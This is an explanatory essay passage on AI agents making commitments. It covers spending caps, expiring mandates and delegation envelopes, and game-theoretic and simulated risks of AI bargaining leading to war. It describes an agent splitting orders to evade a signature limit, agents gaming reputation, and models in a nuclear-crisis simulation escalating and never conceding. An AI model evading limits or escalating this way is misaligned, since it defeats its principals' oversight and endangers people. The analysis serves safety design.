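Public resistance could also slow the process. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for describing a society that slides into disaster without meaningful opposition and in which feedback only ever makes matters worse. Jedlička expects the prospect of powerful AI to provoke political movements and conflict well before the technology arrives, and these could divert or reverse the trend. Amazon and United Airlines already turn buying agents away, though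 probably more to protect their own business than anyone's autonomy. Jedlička makes a good case that a smooth decline is unlikely, but people may fight over AI and still lose control of it.

A more speculative suggestion is that handing important decisions to AI could slow progress. Systems that shared human values might find its speed alarming, as many people do, and be better than people at negotiating a pause. Rivals who could inspect how the systems worked might trust them more. The systems might even hand decisions back to people once the danger had passed. But nobody can yet reliably read a model's intentions from its internal workings, and the suggestion's proponents accept that progress might speed up instead.

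Handing decisions back to people would also require people who could still make them. Someone who only reviews an agent's proposals gets practice in judging solutions, but little in finding suppliers, comparing terms and choosing under pressure. The loss of skill may stay hidden for years, because a reviewer can sound competent long after forgetting how to do the work. A company that wanted to be able to take decisions back would have to keep some people negotiating contracts themselves, even when an agent could do it faster and more cheaply.

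## Can automation be confined to low-stakes commitments?

Competitive pressure to automate is strongest for small, frequent deals, so an obvious compromise is to let agents handle those while humans keep signing the large ones. This can work, but a limit on the size of each deal is not enough. Small commitments can add up to a large loss, an agent can split a large commitment into small ones, and limits tend to rise over time. Firms can guard against all three problems, though most of the safeguards researchers have designed for AI agents are still untested.

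### Forty thousand purchases of $200

Suppose a hotel chain lets an AI agent buy towels, light bulbs and other supplies without a signature, at up to $200 a purchase. The agent makes 40,000 purchases a year at the $200 limit, spending $8 million. One purchase in a hundred is a mistake that wastes the whole $200. If reviewers were no more alert than Anthropic's coding testers, requiring a signature would save money only when a mistake cost more than about $370, so the chain has no reason to require one.

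If the errors are independent, meaning that one mistake doesn't make another more likely, the chain loses about $80,000 a year, with a standard deviation of about $4,000. The chain can budget for this loss because it falls between $72,000 and $88,000 in roughly 19 years out of 20.

Suppose instead that the errors have a single cause, such as a software update that makes the agent misread every supplier's units. The flaw has a 1% chance of appearing in any year, and if it appears, it spoils all 40,000 purchases. The expected loss is still $80,000 a year, but the chain would lose $8 million in one year out of a hundred, on average, and nothing in the others.

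Real agents probably fall between these cases. If *N* purchases of value *v* each go wrong with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the standard deviation of the total loss is *v* × √(*N* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ)). A correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation from $4,000 to about $80,000. An agent's errors are probably somewhat correlated, because the same model handles every purchase under the same instructions.

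### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Automated trading caused such a loss on 1 August 2012, when a fault in order-routing software cost Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what happened.

The software divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had stopped this function when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program and did not retest the function. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on the old function, so the eighth server began running that function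 again, without the counter to stop it.

The software made over 4 million trades from 212 small customer orders in 45 minutes, averaging about 100 shares per trade. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Its loss averaged about $115 per trade, so a limit on the size of each trade would have done little to prevent it.

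Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop an order. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop would have acted almost at once. Instead, senior staff watched the total rise on a screen that displayed no limits and gave no alerts. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault, but nobody acted on them. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which spread the fault to them too.

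The SEC concluded that a second technician checking the installation could have prevented the incident. One person could have checked all eight servers, though nobody could have approved each of the 4 million trades. A firm that uses AI agents may likewise get more from reviewing each change of model, instructions or supplier list than from reviewing the purchases that follow.

### A speed limit that rose with the panic

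A limit can also fail because it depends on the wrong quantity. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a mutual fund group set out to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, using a program that sold them in small pieces. According to the official inquiry, quoted in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), the program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

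This rule limited how fast the program could sell, but the limit rose with trading volume. If the market traded 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program could sell 900 in the next, and if panic tripled the volume, it could sell 2,700. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC, told the US Senate in *Testimony on U.S. Equity Market Structure* that the main share indexes fell more than 5% in five minutes and recovered almost completely within a few more minutes. Prices of 326 securities fell by more than 60%, and exchanges cancelled over 20,000 trades, many of them at a penny a share or less.

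The selling program was only one of the causes. In the statement *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a commissioner of the US futures regulator, points out that bad economic news from Europe had unsettled the markets all day and that buyers were already scarce. Traders who profit from price differences between markets then spread the shock from one market to the next within minutes.

An automatic halt may have ended the fall. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, says its system paused trading for five seconds after the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second. When trading resumed, the price rose more than 40 points. The timing doesn't prove that the pause caused the recovery, and CME was describing its own safeguard. Regulators evidently thought halts were useful, because about six weeks later exchanges began pausing trading in any large company's shares if the price moved 10%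 in five minutes.

Nobody can investigate much during a five-second pause, so if the pause helped, it probably did so by giving other traders time to place orders. A purchasing agent has no other buyers to correct its mistakes, so when it halts, it should stay halted until a person has looked at what went wrong.

### Caps on the total and on the rate

The remedy for accumulation is to limit aggregate exposure, the total possible loss from all of an agent's open commitments. American brokers already have to do something similar. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010) requires controls that block orders above pre-set credit or capital limits. Knight was violating this rule when its software failed.

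Suppose the hotel chain's goods arrive within a week and staff check them on arrival. About $154,000 of purchases are then open at any time. A cap of $200,000 leaves some room for busy weeks and cuts the worst loss from $8 million to $200,000, provided staff notice the bad goods and stop the agent. A purchase should count towards the cap until staff have checked it, even if the chain has already paid.

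A cap on the rate of spending gives people time to react. If the agent can spend at most $40,000 a day, a sudden fault would take more than a day to use up the $46,000 normally left under the total cap. The limit should be a fixed sum, since a percentage of recent spending would rise as the fault drove spending up. These tools are not new, and in 2013 the US futures regulator was already considering limits on the rate of messages and trades, maximum order sizes and trading pauses, according to the National Law Review's *Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) Issues Concept Release on Automated Trading* (2013).

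Occasional human checks also work better against a shared flaw than against scattered errors. Reviewing one purchase in a hundred, at 50 cents a review, costs the chain $200 a year. If a flaw spoils every purchase and the reviewer notices 13.6% of bad ones, finding the flaw would take about seven reviews on average. By then the agent would have made roughly 735 purchases, worth $147,000. This calculation assumes that each review has an independent chance of catching the flaw, but a flaw that produces convincing orders could escape notice every time.

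Caps also stop good purchases. A hotel with a burst pipe may need 300 towels by evening, and the agent will have to ask for approval. That gives managers a reason to set the cap so high that it never interferes, but a cap that high may not protect them. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokers, lists unreasonable daily limits among the failings its examiners have found.

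### Large commitments in small pieces

An agent can get around a limit on each order by splitting a large order into smaller ones. Suppose the candle firm requires a signature on any order above $1,000, and its agent wants 900 gift boxes at $6 each, for a total of $5,400. Six orders of 150 boxes cost $900 each and need no signature. The agent doesn't have to be deceitful to do this. If the software rejects a large order and accepts a small one, an agent that keeps trying to finish its task may discover that small orders go through.

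Outsiders can use the same method. Tomašev and colleagues warn that someone with a harmful aim can divide it into innocent-looking tasks, so that the aim is visible only when the results are combined. An agent that checks each task separately would find no reason to refuse any of them.

Small commitments can also create a large one that nobody agreed to. If the candle firm's agent always buys from one supplier because its boxes are two cents cheaper, after a year the firm might own inserts, labels and a packing machine that fit only those boxes. Changing supplier would then cost $15,000, even though no single order was for more than $2,000. *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* (Holmström, 2026) distinguishes "small" from "low-stakes" for this reason.

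Limits for each counterparty and each purpose address both problems. A $1,000 limit on gift box spending in any 30 days would catch the six orders, even if they went to six suppliers. Capping each supplier at 60% of the year's spending on boxes would keep a second supplier in use, although the firm might lose a bulk discount.

These limits are harder to enforce than a simple cap. A supplier can trade under several names, and an agent that labels its own purchases might call one order "Christmas stock" and the next "samples". The label should come from something the agent doesn't control, such as the supplier's product code. Limits also have to cover all of a firm's agents together. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent delegating work hand over only part of its authority, but ten helpers with $1,000 each can still spend $10,000 unless they share one budget.

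The owner would learn more about their dependence on suppliers by asking once a year what it would cost to leave each one, since a spending limit doesn't measure dependence directly.

### Limits that creep upwards

After six months of good orders, the owner of the candle firm might raise the agent's monthly ceiling by 25%, and do the same every six months after that. Ten such increases take the ceiling from $3,000 to about $28,000 in five years. The owner would have approved every step, but might never have agreed to $28,000 at the start.

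An agent's authority can also grow without anyone deciding to expand it. Holmström describes how companies hand over authority through default settings, permissions and targets for speed. If an agent drafts replies for staff to send to customers, changing one setting would let it send them itself. As staff do less of the analysis, the thresholds at which the agent must consult a human tend to rise.

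Brokers have had similar trouble with trading limits. FINRA's *Market Access* reports that examiners found firms with no procedures for approving changes to their limits during the day or for making sure temporary increases ended.

A good record justifies less trust than it seems to. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can improve its reputation by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks. Even an honest record of $200 purchases is weak evidence of how an agent will handle $20,000 contracts, which can go wrong in other ways. It is also weak evidence against rare shared flaws. If such a flaw has a 1% chance of appearing each year, the hotel chain has a 95% chance of going five years without seeing it.

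The remedy is a mandate that expires. If the candle firm's mandate expires every six months, the agent goes back to only drafting until the owner approves a new one, so the owner's inattention reduces the agent's authority instead of preserving it. Holmström would also require fresh approval after a change of model, instructions or connected software, and would treat every increase in autonomy as a new decision.

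Owners may approve renewals without reading them, as people do with other requests. But renewals come only twice a year, and each covers the whole arrangement, which people seem to examine more carefully than single actions. The renewal form could also show the original limit, so the owner has to justify $28,000 against $3,000, not just against last time's $22,000. An agent could still sign a two-year contract on the last day of its mandate, so the mandate also needs to limit how long any commitment can last.

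### Delegation envelopes

*Toward a Science of Intent* offers a precise way to write such limits down. It uses the term "delegation envelope" for the set of actions that an agent may take without asking. In the deterministic version, an action *a* from the set of available actions *A* belongs to the envelope *D* if it passes four yes-or-no tests:

*D* = {*a* ∈ *A* : σ(*a*) ∧ ε(*a*) ∧ π(*a*) ∧ ι(*a*)}

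The symbol ∧ means "and". An action passes σ if it is what the principal asked for, ε if it is based on acceptable evidence, π if the agent followed a permitted method, and ι if the agent has the authority to take it.

The candle firm's order for 5,000 plain boxes at 40 cents each passes σ if the boxes are the right size and will arrive on time, and ε if the quote came from the supplier within the past week. It passes π if the agent compared three quotes, and ι if the supplier is on the owner's list and the month's total stays within $3,000. If the order passes all four tests, the agent places it. Otherwise the agent must refer the order to the owner or drop it.

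Some of these tests need judgment. The supplier may call its product a "standard mailer", and the agent may be only fairly sure that this is the right box. The risk-sensitive version therefore replaces the yes-or-no answer with a probability:

*D*ᵅ = {*a* ∈ *A* : Pr[σ(*a*) ∧ ε(*a*) ∧ π(*a*) ∧ ι(*a*)] ≥ α(*R*(*a*))}

Here Pr is the probability, given what the agent knows, that the action passes all four tests. *R*(*a*) measures how serious the action is, and α is the confidence required, which never falls as seriousness rises.

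Suppose the agent is 97% sure that the boxes are right, 99% sure that the quote is genuine, and certain of the rest. If the two doubts are independent, the order passes with probability 0.97 × 0.99, or about 96%. The paper gives no formula for the required confidence, α, but the break-even rule for signatures suggests one. If a review costs 50 cents and catches 13.6% of errors, and a mistake costs $50 in return freight, the required confidence is 1 − 0.50 ÷ (0.136 × 50), or about 93%, so the agent can place the order. If the boxes carry the firm's name and cannot be returned, a mistake costs $2,000 and the required confidence rises to 99.8%, so the owner has to sign.

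The agent's probability estimate is the weak point. Tomašev and colleagues note that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong, and an agent that reported 99.9% would be allowed to order the printed boxes as well. Firms would therefore be wise to keep the most important limits, such as the $3,000 ceiling, as yes-or-no tests in ordinary code.

Both versions judge one action at a time, so all 40,000 of the hotel chain's purchases could pass. The paper deals with this by adding a condition *G* on the whole sequence:

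*D*\* = {(*a*₁, …, *a*ₖ) : each *a*ⱼ is in its own envelope, and *G*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₖ) holds}

*G* can cover cumulative risk, the order of steps and separation of duties. For example, a company may let an employee draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not both for the same payment. Caps on aggregate exposure and limits per supplier or purpose also belong in *G*.

On drift, the paper proves that if the set of available actions stays the same, making the four tests stricter can only shrink the envelope. But if the owner tightens every limit and also connects the agent to the firm's credit line, the agent's authority may still grow.

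### Three tiers of authority

Engineers also need to know an agent's limits before they build it. In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) observe that teams often bury these limits in prompts and software settings. They propose a requirements document that sorts actions into three tiers: those the agent may take alone, those it may only propose, and those it may never take, whatever its instructions.

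Their main example is a hospital agent that helps prepare patients for discharge. It can read charts and compare medication lists on its own, and draft discharge instructions for a clinician to approve, but it can never sign a discharge order. The candle firm might let its agent order plain boxes and propose printed ones, but bar it from signing a two-year contract. If ordinary code enforces the ban, the agent can't sign even if a persuasive supplier or a hidden instruction leads it to try.

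The document also sets out when the agent must stop, for instance after a set number of attempts or when a deadline passes. This would help prevent splitting, because an agent that runs into a $1,000 limit would have to hand the order over instead of looking for a way around it.

Arora and colleagues would first require the team to show that the task needs an agent. They reject using an agent to review computer code because a simpler use of a language model would do. Reordering plain boxes might fail the same test, since a ten-line script can do it. Some low-stakes commitments are so routine that it is safest to automate them without an AI agent.

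Tomašev and colleagues would also match permissions to stakes. Agents would hold standing permissions for routine, reversible tasks, but for serious ones they would receive permission only for the length of the task, with human approval where appropriate. Suspicious behaviour by an agent, or a sudden drop in its reputation, would automatically cancel its permissions and any it had passed to other agents.

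### When silence counts as approval

A veto window suits commitments that are too large for a mandate but too urgent to wait for a signature. It differs from sign-off only when nobody responds. If one order in a hundred is bad and the owner misses the notices, sign-off delays 99 good orders for every bad one it stops, while a veto window lets all of them through. The window is therefore cheaper unless a bad order costs more than 99 times as much as a delayed good one. If each delayed order costs the candle firm $10, a window makes sense for bad orders that cost up to about $990.

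The window should run only while the owner is at work; otherwise an order announced on Friday evening will take effect before Monday. The firm should also limit how many windods can be open at once, because forty notices in an afternoon would probably get little attention. Orders still waiting in a window should count towards the cap on aggregate exposure. Knight's position limits left out outstanding orders, so they understated what Knight could lose.

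Tomašev and colleagues describe a related arrangement for work that one agent does for another. The agent doing the work puts down a deposit, and payment goes through unless the customer objects within a set period and puts down a matching sum. If they cannot settle the dispute automatically, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides. The arrangement protects the customer's money but comes too late to prevent the commitment. The candle firm could avoid paying for the wrong boxes but still lack boxes it can use.

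### What has been tested

Finance has used caps and halts for years, but nobody has tested most of the newer designs:

| Safeguard | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Caps on total exposure | Required of US brokers; Knight's loss shows what can happen when a limit cannot stop orders |
| Automatic halts | In use on exchanges; prices recovered after the 2010 pause, perhaps because of it |
| Expiring mandates | Proposed by Holmström, with an invented example from customer billing |
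| Delegation envelopes | A conceptual framework with no experiment |
| Tiers in requirements documents | Two worked examples and advice from two practitioners |
| DeepMind's graduated permissions | Proposed only |
| Veto windows | Suggested after the chip-trading experiment, which did not include one |

Yan's experiment is the closest test of tiers, and its result is discouraging. People who set "allow", "ask" and "never" rules in advance stopped less of the agent's overreach than people who reviewed every action. But those rules covered only broad categories and didn't cap total spending. Once set, a cap in the payment software doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

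Confining automation to low-stakes commitments therefore looks most workable where software can count the stakes, such as money spent or the number of open orders. It protects much less well against dependence on a supplier or informal promises that never pass through a payment system.

Even a good cap limits only one principal's losses. If 10,000 companies rent the same purchasing agent, each can stay within a $200,000 cap while a shared flaw costs them $2 billion together. Tomašev and colleagues warn that reliance on a few underlying models could turn a single fault into a chain of failures across a market. No company can prevent that by tightening its own agent's mandate.

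## Could commitments between AI agents lead to catastrophe?

They could, if agents that control weapons or vital resources bind their principals to demands that clash. Each agent might serve its own principal faithfully and still help start a fight that neither principal wanted. This differs from a shared software flaw, which does harm because many agents make the same mistake. The case for taking this risk seriously rests on game theory and simulations, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely it is. The theory also shows how requiring a human signature could prevent such a fight, and why a country that was alone in keeping that requirement might be at a disadvantage.

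### The advantage of being unable to back down

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and whoever swerves loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. The economist Thomas Schelling applied this kind of reasoning to bargaining and war in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Giving up a choice can be an advantage if the commitment is credible, meaning the other side has good reason to believe it. Leskelä points out in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that credible commitments can stabilize an agreement that benefits both sides, but can also make threats more effective.

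Suppose two countries share a river that carries 100 units of water a year, and each has an AI agent negotiate its share. If both agents wait and talk, they agree on 50 each. Either agent could instead lock in a demand for 60, for instance by handing the talks to a successor program that cannot accept less. If the rival's agent sees this in time, it does better to take the remaining 40 than to fight. But news of a locked-in demand takes time to arrive and to check. If both agents lock in before either can confirm the other's demand, their demands total 120 units, 20 more than the river carries. The countries go to war, wreck each other's dams and end up with 10 each.

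DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes this trap with two AIs that each demand 60% of something. (CLR is the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems.) The other numbers here are invented. One country's share depends on both agents' choices:

| | Rival waits | Rival locks in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent waits** | 50 | 40 |
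| **Agent locks in 60** | 60 | 10 |

The better choice depends on how likely the rival is to lock in. If that probability is *p*, locking in gives an average of 60 − 50*p* units and waiting gives 50 − 10*p*. These are equal when *p* is 0.25, so if both agents lock in with that probability, neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone. Game theorists call this an equilibrium. Both agents then lock in one time in 16, causing a war that destroys 80 units. The countries together therefore lose 5 units on average, and each can expect 47.5. There are also two equilibria in which one side always locks in and the other always yields, but the agents would need some way to settle which side yields.

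Requiring a human signature can make war less likely. Suppose one country's minister must approve any locked-in demand, which takes a day, while news of the rival's demand arrives within ten minutes. The minister will nearly always see the rival's demand before signing, and can accept 40 instead of starting a war. But a rival that knows about this requirement can safely lock in 60 every time. If both countries require a signature, a war would start only if the two ministers signed within ten minutes of each other. One country might still commit first and take 60, but on average each gets about 50.

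Each country therefore gains by dropping its signature, whatever the other does. It gets 60 instead of about 50 if the rival keeps its signature, and 47.5 instead of 40 if the rival drops it. Yet both do worse if both drop their signatures than if both keep them. The two box suppliers faced the same kind of dilemma, but the damage in their case was a few million dollars.

Most commerce lacks the conditions for a disaster. If the candle firm's agent commits to paying no more than 38 cents a box and the supplier's agent commits to accepting no less than 42, there is no sale, and each side looks for another partner. The two countries, by contrast, have no other river, and failing to agree causes damage beyond the loss of a deal.

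### When both sides misjudge each other

Equilibrium reasoning offers some comfort, because the worse a conflict would be, the less often the agents risk it. If a conflict leaves each side with *c* units, each locks in with probability 10 ÷ (50 − *c*), and the average joint loss is 200 ÷ (50 − *c*):

| What a conflict leaves each side | Chance that each side locks in | Chance of conflict | Average joint loss |
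|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 1 in 16 | 5 |
| 0 | 20% | 1 in 25 | 4 |
| −150 | 5% | 1 in 400 | 1 |
| −950 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 |

This comfort depends on each agent knowing how likely the other is to lock in. Suppose each side would lose 150 units in a conflict, and both agents put the rival's chance of locking in at 4% instead of the correct 5%. Locking in then seems worth 51.6 units and waiting 49.6, so both lock in. An error of one percentage point on each side has raised the chance of conflict from 1 in 400 to certainty.

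In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026), DiGiovanni drops the assumption that agents reach an equilibrium. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each choose a program that decides what to demand and what to do if talks fail. Bargaining itself starts once each agent knows the other's program. Before that, an agent can bind itself to all or part of a program. It can also open or close the channels through which it learns of the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking longer and developing better ways to commit.

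A program can respond to what the other program would do. Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually give in, and otherwise accept no less than half and fight if they disagree. This is more flexible than a fixed demand for 60, but the two still fight if Bob has already committed to demanding 70.

An early, aggressive demand helps Bob only if it influences Alice, so she might choose not to learn what he has done until a better program is ready. If Bob does the same, each may commit without knowing what the other has done.

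The model gives no probabilities. It also leaves out reputation, private information and the choices of human developers, so it cannot show how often human approval would prevent a conflict. But it allows agents to commit at different times, to commit in stages and to be wrong about each other, all of which seem likely in practice.

It is uncertain whether AI agents can make commitments this firm. Leskelä notes that early writing on AI safety often imagined agents reading each other's source code. That approach suits programs built from clear principles better than today's systems, which developers train and cannot fully interpret. Even an agent that rebuilt itself to be easy to inspect might first have secretly changed something in its surroundings. Agents could jointly build a much larger system to judge whether each of them intends to keep its promises, but running it might take more resources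 than the agreements were worth. They could also rely on chains of trust. If A trusts B because they share software, and B trusts C because of past dealings, then A and C can deal through B.

The danger in the river game comes from agents that can bind themselves faster than they can check each other's commitments. If checking were instant, the second agent would see that the first had already committed and would yield. Agents would also gain nothing by locking in if none of them could commit credibly.

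### Why asking a human may not be enough

An obvious safeguard is for an agent to ask its principal before doing anything drastic. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), by Jesse Clifton, Sammy Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni, considers agents that try to do what their principals want. Such an agent could still start a conflict that its principal would have rejected on reflection, but only if it bargains badly or misunderstands what the principal would accept, and consulting the principal doesn't correct the error.

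An AI agent may be unable to consult its principal for at least six reasons. There may be no time, since an agent with seconds to answer an ultimatum cannot wait for a cabinet meeting. The principal may also be out of reach or dead. DiGiovanni's research agenda gives the example of developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war had killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could not adopt a safer way of bargaining that required such a change.

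An agent might also see no reason to ask its principal, either because it is confident that it knows what the principal wants or because it doesn't notice that a promise rules out later choices. The river agent could tell its rival that its country "will never accept less than half" and treat this as ordinary bargaining talk, even though backing down later would make all of the country's other threats less believable.

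When the agent does ask, the answer depends heavily on what the agent reports. A minister with ten minutes to decide whether to back a threat will probably rely on the agent's forecast of the rival's reaction, and an honest but mistaken agent will pass its mistake on to the minister. Kahn warns that relying too much on automated systems in national security makes accidents, misjudgments and unintended escalation more likely. Leaders may also decline to step in once fighting has started, because they think the agent will handle a fast-moving war better than they would.

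The remaining reason is the most awkward, because the principal deliberately avoids being consulted. If a minister can overrule the agent, a rival can try to frighten the minister into doing so. The agent's threats are more credible if everyone knows that nobody can stop it, so full delegation works like throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible precisely because humans have less control over them.

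More capable agents would make some of these failures rarer, particularly misunderstandings and bad forecasts. But they would not weaken the motive for shutting the human out, and might strengthen it, since leaders will be more willing to hand control to a system they trust.

### The flash war

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes a "flash war". Two countries build AI systems that watch each other's arsenals, and each country threatens to annihilate the other if it detects an attack. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. In another, people monitor the systems under public orders to retaliate, and a malfunction misinforms one of the teams, which starts the same war. Human monitoring adds little protection when the people have committed to act on whatever the systems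 report.

Carl Shulman had argued that honest AI advisers would warn governments of a coming disaster. In the comments, Jesse Clifton replied with a different scenario, which requires no malfunction and in which nobody knowingly takes an enormous risk. Leaders hand most military decisions to AI systems because they mistakenly believe the systems are extremely competent at making them. The systems make hair-trigger commitments, tell the leaders, and persuade them in good faith that this is the best strategy. Something then triggers the commitments. The fighting moves too fast for the leaders to intervene, or they decide that their best hope is to keep relying on the systems. Each system remains unsure how determined the other side is, and the systems fight on until humanity is extinct or civilisation has collapsed beyond recovery.

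Shulman found it hard to believe that leaders would delegate so completely and irreversibly to systems so incompetent. An AI powerful enough to launch nuclear weapons without direction from human leaders should not be awful at forecasting the risk of doing so. Bargaining could still end in mutual destruction, Shulman allowed, but on average the outcome should not come as much of a surprise, because the AI would have given its leaders calibrated forecasts. (A forecaster is calibrated if events it rates as 10% likely happen about 10% of the time.)

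Clifton replied that leaders might assume the systems were good at military bargaining because they had succeeded in other fields, and that competition might push leaders to use them before anyone had properly tested that ability. Governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. Clifton added that if leaders could tell how well a system handles conflict, it might be only because researchers had already built the necessary simulations and inspection tools.

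Shulman's argument is strong against any plan that an honest adviser would say has a serious chance of killing everyone, but weaker against small risks that leaders accept repeatedly. Suppose an adviser correctly puts the chance of war at 1 in 400 for each dispute, and leaders accept that risk for a bigger share of the river. Over 100 such disputes, the chance of at least one war is about 22%, even though every forecast was accurate.

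### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

Payne's study offers some evidence on how well AI models judge one another in a crisis. Three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with more than 300 turns. On each turn, both players reflected on the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this had happened.

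At least one side made nuclear threats or went on nuclear alert in every game. Many games went further:

| Model | Reached the use of tactical nuclear weapons | Reached threats of strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, in one game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because simulated accidents worsened choices that were already extreme.

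No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available, even when it was losing badly. The most accommodating action any of them took was returning to the starting position, which made up about 7% of choices. In the river game, once one side has locked in its demand, peace depends on the other side giving way and accepting 40. If agents never gave way, a single locked-in demand would cause a war.

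Credibility did not prevent conflict either. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than compliance, and conflict sped up when both sides found each other highly credible. This doesn't refute Schelling, because the driver in his game of chicken wins only if the other driver is willing to swerve.

The results also bear on the argument between Clifton and Shulman. The models usually forecast their opponents well, but some failed at decisive moments. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost every time. With a deadline, it won 75% of its games, often by escalating sharply near the end. In one of these games, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns. On the last turn, Gemini predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it threatened. GPT-5.2 instead chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which a simulated accident turned into all-out war. In another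 game, Gemini wrote that such empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, but still forecast a lesser move.

An adviser can therefore notice a danger and still give the wrong forecast, which supports Clifton's premise. The support is limited because these are older models, and a more capable one might have drawn the right conclusion from the same evidence. Every game produced a winner, which may have encouraged the models to fight for victory, and no lives depended on the result. Payne did not run the same games with human players, though the paper cites earlier work by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. The models' announcements also did not bind them, so the study tests their judgment under threat but not what happens when agents can lock in a demand.

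Such misjudgments can matter even when humans choose the final action. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania warns that commanders under time pressure may increasingly defer to the AI. It argues that human involvement may only delay an AI-driven escalation unless all sides have a way to halt it. In some cases, human intervention could make things worse by adding uncertainty to an already unstable exchange.

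In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who works at the Center for a New American Security, said he expected the need for speed to push humans out of battlefield decisions, though he thought this would take decades. That leaves governments time to agree on limits, but a promise to keep humans in control of the final decision may not be enough. The American and Chinese presidents' 2024 statement on human control covers the decision to use nuclear weapons. Before anyone reaches that decision, AI agents might already have moved forces, set deadlines and issued threats that leaders would find humiliating to withdraw.

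### Commitments that could prevent a conflict

Firm commitments could also make war less likely. Leskelä notes that, according to standard theories of international relations, wars are hard to avoid indefinitely mainly because countries cannot reliably bind themselves to peace. They spend heavily on weapons partly because a neighbour's promise might not last. If AI agents could make promises that others could check, countries might avoid some of these wars and some of this spending.

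One tool is a conditional commitment. The river agent could bind itself to accept 50 if and only if its rival has bound itself to the same rule. Neither side then has to go first and risk exploitation. This works only if each agent can verify the other's rule and both agree that 50 is the right share. An upstream country might claim 60 because the rain falls on its mountains.

DiGiovanni's research agenda focuses on safe Pareto improvements, which do not require such agreement. A safe Pareto improvement changes how agents bargain in a way that leaves all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. For example, the two countries could agree to bargain as before, but to settle any breakdown with a simulated war instead of a real one, and to honour its result. If both lock in 60 and the simulation ends in a draw, they divide the river equally, the dams remain standing, and each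 country gets 50 instead of 10. Single combat between champions, which could spare their armies, is a rough historical precedent.

However, making conflict less damaging can encourage bolder demands. With the simulation in place, locking in a demand for 60 units yields 60 if the rival waits and 50 if it doesn't, which is 10 more than waiting would yield in either case. This does no harm if both countries honour the arrangement. But if one makes a bolder demand because it is counting on the simulation, and the other then refuses to take part, they fight a real war.

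DiGiovanni therefore expects agents to join such a scheme only if joining does not lead the other side to ask for more. One possible test is that an agent makes the same demand whether or not its rival takes part. A stricter test is that it would have made that demand even if it had known from the start that the rival would refuse. An agent that asks for 60 in either case, but would have asked for 50 if it had known this, passes only the first test.

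In earlier work, DiGiovanni and colleagues found conditions under which each agent would choose to join and none would end up worse off than if it had conceded. In the river game, that would guarantee each country at least 40. But the proof assumes that agents commit independently, hold certain beliefs about rivals that stay out, and can check how each other's programs would have responded to different commitments. Real agents may not meet these assumptions.

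DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements anyway, but that early systems or their developers might accidentally rule them out by making a hasty commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend such commitments, and has so far found most of them poor at reasoning about the subject. Some critics would leave these problems to future AI assistants, which may solve them far faster than people can. That is reasonable for most of the theory, but the assistants may come too late to help if a country has already locked in its demand.

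AI delegates are a less exotic idea. Each country's delegate would learn what its government wants, ask about anything important that was unclear, and negotiate through a neutral mediator system that can receive confidential information from both sides without passing it on. If the upstream country needs water mainly in April and the downstream country mainly in August, the mediator could find a timetable that suits both better than an even split. The delegates would only draft a proposal and bring it back to their governments.

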